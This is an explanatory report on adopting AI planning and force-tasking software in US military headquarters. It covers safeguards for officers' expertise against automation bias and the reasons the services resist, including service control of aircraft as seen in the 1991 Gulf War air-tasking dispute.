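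| Planning by hand first | Officers form their own view before they see the machine's | Time on each plan | Indirect, from studies of learning and automation bias |
| Exercises without the system | Staffs practise their fallback and find out who can't plan | Scarce exercise time | Indirect, from pilots and doctors |
| Neocentaur model | Schools teach officers which kind of AI suits which headquarters, and how people drift into obeying it | New software and more education | Classroom and wargame trials, without published scores |
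| Pilot headquarters | The Pentagon finds problems in one place before changing every staff | One headquarters may perform worse for a time | Nobody has run one |

The competence line comes from Reid's *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (2026). Reid wants leaders to sort tasks into those machines should take over, those people and machines should do together, and those soldiers must still be able to do alone. For the river crossing, a brigade might leave the fuel calculations to software, have an officer build the timetable with the software, and require every planner to be able to recognize without help that the bridge will jam.

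It is hard to decide which skills officers must keep and which they can hand over, because one skill may depend on another. Officers may learn to see the jam by doing the arithmetic for a few years, in which case a brigade that handed over the arithmetic would lose both skills. Reid makes commanders responsible for deciding what their soldiers must be able to do. If each commander set a different standard, an officer who moved every two years would have to keep adjusting, so the Army would need a common list of the most important skills. Even a rough list would help, because every other safeguard requires somebody to know which skills to protect.

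Planning by hand first directly addresses automation bias. The Army War College team that anchored on the software's plan would at least have had something to compare it with if it had already sketched its own. Officers are unlikely to start by hand unless they are required to. One division's operations officer said that people who are short of staff or experience in a crisis find it easier "to edit than create".

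Planning by hand would add less time than it might seem if officers did it only for some problems. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, people needed 19 minutes to produce a plan. If a machine's plan took six minutes, including five for checking, and crews also planned every tenth problem by hand before seeing the machine's plan, the average would rise from six minutes to 7.9, still less than half of 19. Crews could skip the manual planning in an emergency.

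The service would also have a record of plans the same officers made by hand, alongside the machine's plans for the same problems. Over a few years, this record would show whether officers were losing skill, which nobody seems to be measuring now. Planning a sample by hand is cheap and provides this evidence, so it looks like the best place for a service to start.

Exercises without the system test whether a whole staff can cope. The services have neglected such practice before. More than a decade ago Paul Kaminski, then chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said the department was "falling way short" in preparing to fight without its networks and other key systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Degraded Operations Prep Gets Poor Grade* reports that Kaminski thought the Marines trained individuals well for this. One exercise a year without the system would give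 a major two during a normal tour as operations officer. Two would show her what she can't do, but probably wouldn't teach her to do it. Staffs would learn more if the organisers cut the network without warning, in the middle of a plan the software had made.

The neocentaur model is the most elaborate proposal. Barry and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, build on an existing distinction between a "centaur", in which a human directs the machine, and a "minotaur", in which the machine directs the human. They warn of "minotaur drift", in which busy officers gradually let software make decisions they were supposed to make. They want leaders to prevent this entirely at the strategic level and to allow it at lower levels only by deliberate choice.

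Barry and Wilcox would also give headquarters more deterministic AI, which always gives the same answer to the same question. It could work out in seconds how much time and fuel a brigade needs to drive from an airport to its positions, a calculation that takes a talented planner several hours. But they would probably keep purely generative tools that write courses of action away from planning and supply teams. This would protect the posts where majors learn most. Intelligence and artillery sections would get more automation, so officers there would get less practice.

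Deterministic software can still be wrong. If nobody had recorded that the ship's crew was exhausted, the software would send them every time. But its consistency helps officers learn, because an officer who finds a fault can expect to find it again. Barry and Wilcox say that the War College has tried the model in classes and wargames, but they don't report how much better its students then judged a machine's plans.

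Richards and Arrington's pilot headquarters would mainly test whether a smaller staff works. To protect expertise as well, the pilot would have to run longer than most. Its first staff would have learned to plan by hand, so good early results would prove little about how later staffs would perform. The Pentagon could get an earlier warning of any loss of expertise by sending new captains there and, once a year, giving them and captains in an ordinary headquarters the same planning problem to solve without software. It would then have to follow both groups into their next jobs, because officers move on quickly and the effects may not show until they are majors.

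## Why parts of the services resist

A headquarters testing machine-controlled tasking would need a commander willing to give up part of a working staff. Some commanders would refuse, and an outsider might struggle to tell why.

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports learning from a defence official that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Without that explanation, other reasons would have been plausible. The crew might have feared for their jobs. The captain might not have wanted to answer for a machine's mistakes, or to let another service's headquarters direct the ship through software. The captain might also have wanted the update but been waiting for security approval.

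Reluctance to adopt machine-controlled force tasking could come from doubt that the tool works, defence of jobs and professional identity, concern for a commander's authority and accountability, or a service's wish to control its own forces. It could also come from practical obstacles rather than opposition. These causes need different remedies. A good trial might have satisfied the captain, but it wouldn't reassure a major about to lose their post.

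### Doubt that the tool works

People who doubt a tool should change their minds when they see it work. Early pilots had reason to distrust their instruments, since a magnetic compass could start rotating in flight. In 1929 Jimmy Doolittle, then an Army lieutenant, made an entire flight, including the landing, under a hood that hid everything except the instruments. According to War on the Rocks, pilots with instrument training have learned to trust their instruments ever since. Lieutenant Nguyen was sceptical at the start of the Air Force's DASH 3 trial but came to trust the tools more by using them.

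Someone who objects to the tool for reasons other than doubt about whether it works can always ask for one more test. Organisers could guard against this by asking sceptics before a trial what result would satisfy them. If the tool achieves that result and a sceptic then raises a new objection, doubt about the tool probably wasn't their main reason for resisting it.

### Jobs and professional identity

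According to CNAS (2020), a report from a Washington research institute, a 2019 RAND report found that people resisted AI partly out of concern about "the potential loss of an individual's value to the organization". A battle manager might understandably share this concern. But people don't always defend their own jobs. Canter, for example, has held the staff posts he wants to automate.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a case where identity seems to have mattered. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The aviation brigade's commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. But in 2016, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against investing in more drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said. He was objecting to what drones would displace, so better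 drones would have strengthened his objection.

From 2014, the Army paired Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow, but treated it as a helper for the helicopter pilots. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The crews had sound practical reasons for this, even if their generals were prejudiced against drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could, and the pilots were too busy to manage it.

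The Army could separate the two motives by offering the same tool to two similar units and guaranteeing every post in one of them for five years. If only that unit accepted the tool, the other probably refused because its members were worried about their jobs.

### Authority and accountability

Commanders also worry about who decides and who takes the blame. The headline of Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) attributes this position on AI to commanders. Pentagon policy requires that people using autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Steckler notes, the policy leaves a lot of room to interpret "appropriate", so a cautious commander and a bold one could both claim to be following it.

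Some officers think machine-controlled force tasking will weaken mission command, since software would choose how subordinates carry out their tasks. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, reply that the networks mosaic warfare relies on "augment" mission command. They expect soldiers to give a machine an objective, its purpose and any limits, much as they would a subordinate. This works only if the software interprets those words as the soldier does, and Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect data from exercises and classes to help with that. Even if the software interprets an order correctly, though, a commander can't hold the software responsible for carrying out the order badly.

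A clear rule about who approves a plan and who answers for it might remove a commander's concern about accountability, but more accurate software won't. An experiment with senior officers looked at accuracy and human control separately.

### What war college officers trusted

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine versions of an imaginary war in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The versions randomly varied features such as the AI's precision, how much it did by itself and how many civilians died. Officers answered on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to scores from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

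Officers' average trust in the AI was 0.59 when it had moderate precision and 0.70 when it had maximum precision. Their trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, but was lower when people operated the AI manually and when it was fully autonomous (0.59). Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths.

Lushenko estimated that moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, while moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. If these effects add together, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system only slightly more than a moderately precise one under shared control. They seem to value human control in itself, beyond its effect on accuracy. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". But officers might also have wanted a human involved because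 they doubted the stated precision would hold in a real war.

Trust was also higher with regulation, averaging 0.67 under international oversight and 0.66 under American oversight. Whether China or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to trust. A clear rule about who is in charge may therefore do more to win over senior officers than an appeal to the arms race.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members generally question the merits of working with machines. But nearly all the averages in the paper's experiment were above neutral, which suggests a milder attitude. The experiment asked about military technology in general, not software that assigns forces, and much better models have come out since. It also didn't vary whether the officers' own jobs would survive or which service would control the system, so it can't show how much those concerns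 matter.

Officers' stated trust in AI may also differ from how they act. They can be wary of it in a survey and still defer to it in a wargame, as the Army War College team did.

### Each service's own forces

Each service wants to decide how the units it trains and equips will fight, and this affects the software. According to McGiffin, in 2024 each service was building its own network to link sensors and weapons. A joint team coordinated the three projects, but each answered to its own service. McGiffin warned that the networks might be only partly interoperable and need patches to connect them. There could be good technical reasons for separate projects, since a ship and an infantry battalion need different equipment. But a service mainly protecting its control would still resist sharing after engineers had solved the technical problems.

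Machine-controlled force tasking would sharpen this conflict. Today, if an air commander wants Marine jets, somebody has to ask the Marines, and the Marine component commander can bargain. Clark and colleagues propose replacing the component commanders. Software could then draw a jet from one service and a ship from another, and reassign both an hour later. A service would struggle to promise its troops that its own aircraft would be there when they needed them.

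Suppose a Marine general holds back 20 jets in case the enemy attacks the Marines on the ground. The control system could use them to destroy six more targets every night. If an attack comes on one night in five, the Marines give up about 30 targets for each attack they are ready for. Holding the jets back is sensible if being ready for an attack is worth more than destroying 30 targets. Software can make that comparison once somebody gives it a value for being ready, but the Marine general and the joint commander may honestly disagree about the value. An outsider who sees only 20 idle jets can't tell whether the general is protecting troops or the Marines' control over their own aircraft.

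### Marine and Navy aircraft in the Gulf War

The services had this argument before the 1991 Gulf War, with no software involved. Lieutenant General Charles Horner of the Air Force was the first officer to serve in wartime as joint force air component commander, a position created in 1986. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he oversaw 100,876 coalition sorties (flights by one aircraft) between 17 January and 28 February 1991. Horner meant to control the fixed-wing aircraft of every service through one daily air tasking order.

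The Air Force wanted to send aircraft wherever they would do most for the whole campaign. Having one commander and one order quickly gave US forces unity of effort and gave allies a single point of contact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support*. The Marines saw their aircraft as part of the same team as their infantry, "no different from artillery and tanks", in the words of a history quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marine Air in the Mainstream*. They feared that troops would wait much longer for air support under a central system.

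Marines preferred to divide the theatre by area, as the services had done over North Vietnam. Some senior Navy aviators wanted a similar division between the Navy and the Air Force. Horner rejected their proposal as a poor use of American air power, according to Weapons and Warfare. A 1986 agreement didn't settle the matter, because it let the Marine commander keep operational control of Marine aircraft but also left room for the joint commander to use them as he saw fit.

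The commanders struck a deal in September 1990, four months before the air war began. *Planning a Storm*, part of a Marine Corps history of the war, gives the terms:

| Marine aircraft | Who would direct them |
|---|---|
| Intruder bombers and Prowler jamming aircraft | Horner, for all sorties |
| Hornet fighters | Horner for half the sorties, the Marines for the rest |
| Harrier attack jets and helicopters | The Marines |

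Once the war started, the Marines used the aircraft they had kept to get around decisions they disliked. Their staff tried several times to put the headquarters of the Iraqi III Corps, which faced them in Kuwait, on Horner's target list. The planners refused because they didn't consider it a strategic target, so the Marines attacked it themselves. They had to wait several days, because the joint plan took up most of their sorties at first. After that, Marine aircraft flew fewer joint missions each day, and by February the Marine commander, Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, was setting the target priorities in his own area. The tasking order was also a practical problem, because it ran to several hundred pages a day and overwhelmed the communications of the Marine and Navy units receiving it.

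A later Air Force study called the deal acceptable "in the interest of harmony", mainly because the Air Force had aircraft to spare. That makes the precedent less reassuring, because if aircraft had been scarce, letting the Marines keep their Hornets would have left some targets unhit.

Boomer was less protective of Marine aircraft than some of his officers. He later said that some Marines felt only a Marine commander could task those aircraft, and added, "I don't think that's true and I don't think it's wise."

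In *Joint Operations in the Gulf War*, a thesis for an Air Force school, Carpenter (1994) tried to sort out the motives in disputes like this one. Carpenter called a decision rational if the officer had enough information and chose what was best for the whole force. A decision was organisational if it came mainly from habit, missing information or one service's point of view. It was political if it came from bargaining or served the interests of an officer or organisation.

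Carpenter concluded that component commanders and their superiors generally acted rationally. The officers below them usually did too, but sometimes made poor decisions, mostly for organisational reasons and only slightly for political ones. Carpenter interviewed many of the senior officers, including Horner and Boomer, and they had good reason to describe their own conduct as rational. Carpenter admits that selfish motives are the hardest to prove, because people rarely confess to them.

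Judging by the thesis, machine-controlled force tasking could reduce the disputes that come from missing information by showing every service the same data. But Clark and colleagues would replace the component commanders, who settled the argument in 1990, so the services would have to agree such deals beforehand and write them into the control system. For example, they could let it use every Intruder, half of the Hornet sorties and no Harriers. This would probably make the Marines more willing to join, but each restriction would stop the software from choosing some of the better combinations that the concept depends on.

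### Obstacles that are not opposition

Sometimes everyone in a headquarters wants a tool but can't use it. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Navy was keeping only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. Security approval can also cause long delays, as one contractor warned when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* contrasts Ukrainian volunteers, who can field useful military AI software in weeks, with parts of the Pentagon that struggle to do so with far more time and money.

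A lack of clean data or of permission to use a tool is fairly easy to recognise, because users complain about the delay. If a staff has both and still leaves the tool switched off, there is another reason.

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as the main example. Most of these kinds have little to do with officers not wanting the technology.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler | Source of any reluctance |
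|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for the best models | None |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Jobs and identity |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Partly service control, since the services held the money and chose the drones |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Outside the services |
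| Industrial challenges | Drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and other parts | None |
| Testing and evaluation | A drone helicopter took seven years from contract to clearance | None |
| Integration | The warship captain delayed the AI update | Doubt that the tool works |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait an hour for permission to fire | Authority and accountability |

Planning software would avoid some of these problems because it needs no batteries or factories. Steckler agrees that software alone is simpler to build and spread. But it depends even more than a drone does on good data about every unit, and all the services must supply that data.

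### Pressure from above

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, published in January 2026, orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. According to Steckler, the strategy calls for reinventing how the military operates rather than just adding AI to existing work. It also aims to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. Together, these demands leave officers little time to find out whether each model works.

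The war with Iran added to the pressure. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. An officer who asks to slow down now has to argue against those figures, but can answer, as Steckler does, that the speed has not brought strategic success in Iran.

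The Air Force is trying to persuade its people to use AI as well as ordering them to. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service's plans depend on making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, which will take new doctrine, training and permissions. In the AFA panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey described the goal as "high trust human machine teams". In May, the service's senior enlisted leader announced training in the basics of AI for every airman but gave no start date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*.

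MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, has argued that leadership, culture and risk management must help build trust in AI, because modern systems are too complex for technical transparency alone to suffice. Chapa has a point, since no general can trace a recommendation through a large neural network. But a respected leader can also persuade people to trust a bad tool. The Air Force should therefore judge its trust-building campaign by which plans crews accept, rather than by how much airmen say they trust AI. During exercises, it could mix bad plans in with good ones and measure how often crews accept each kind. The campaign would be succeeding if crews accepted more of the good plans without accepting more of the bad ones.

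Airmen also hear conflicting advice from prominent people. In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Less than two months later, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall argued for letting AI make decisions once it is better at them than people (Military Times).

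The Pentagon has weakened its ability to show whether tools work. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74% and the budget by 80%. Two former directors of the office warned that troops might get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". If the Pentagon has less evidence to offer sceptical officers, their doubts will last longer and look more like stubbornness.

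### Self-interest or expert warning

Advocates of faster adoption can point to good technology that the services were slow to use. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) cites early laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both were technically workable long before they were widely used, and Kreps attributes the delay to long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine. On this reading, officers who resist machine-controlled force tasking are protecting familiar jobs and commands while an enemy catches up.

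Others see resistance as useful. In the 1950s the Army reorganised its divisions to fight on an atomic battlefield, but it abandoned this design, known as the Pentomic Army, a few years later. An article in War on the Rocks uses this case to argue that the Pentagon's slowness may be saving it "from its own enthusiasm". Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues for caution more generally, because commercial AI works well in orderly institutions and war may not offer such conditions. Staff officers already see this problem in battalions' unreliable fuel reports.

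Both sides choose their examples with hindsight. Laser-guided bombs worked and the Pentomic Army didn't, but an officer who objected to either at the time could have been selfish, wise or both. Carpenter's findings suggest that officers also commonly resist because they can't see the whole picture and so follow their own service's habits, which is neither selfishness nor an expert warning.

The Pentagon can learn more from objectors' predictions than from their motives. A general who wants to keep a staff of 60 may still be right that a staff of 20 will fail when the network goes down. If objectors write down what they expect to go wrong, an exercise can test it. In 1990 the Marines expected a central system to neglect targets that mattered to them, and the III Corps headquarters did go unattacked for days. But that doesn't prove the system was wrong, because Horner's planners may have had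 better uses for the aircraft.

Motives matter more where nobody can test the prediction in peacetime, as with much of campaign planning. Researchers could study them by extending Lushenko's experiment. They would describe a control system to several hundred officers, keeping its accuracy and the rules about who approves its plans constant, and randomly vary whether the officer's own kind of post survives and which service runs the system. If support fell sharply when the post disappeared, self-interest would explain part of the resistance. If support depended mostly on accuracy and human control, the officers' objections would deserve more weight as professional judgments. No published study appears to have done this.

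In the cases Steckler describes, people resisted for different reasons. The captain who delayed the update and the crews who left their Shadows behind had practical reasons, and the people closest to the equipment seem to have judged it well. The general who worried about crewed aircraft was defending an institution. These cases are too few to show which motive is more common, but they suggest that the Pentagon should listen most closely to the people who would have to use the software.

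The Army may not find out that its commanders are resisting a control system. Steckler's old squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to working with the Shadow drone. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report problems. If the Army introduced a control system in the same way, commanders might praise the software in their reports while having their staffs plan by hand.
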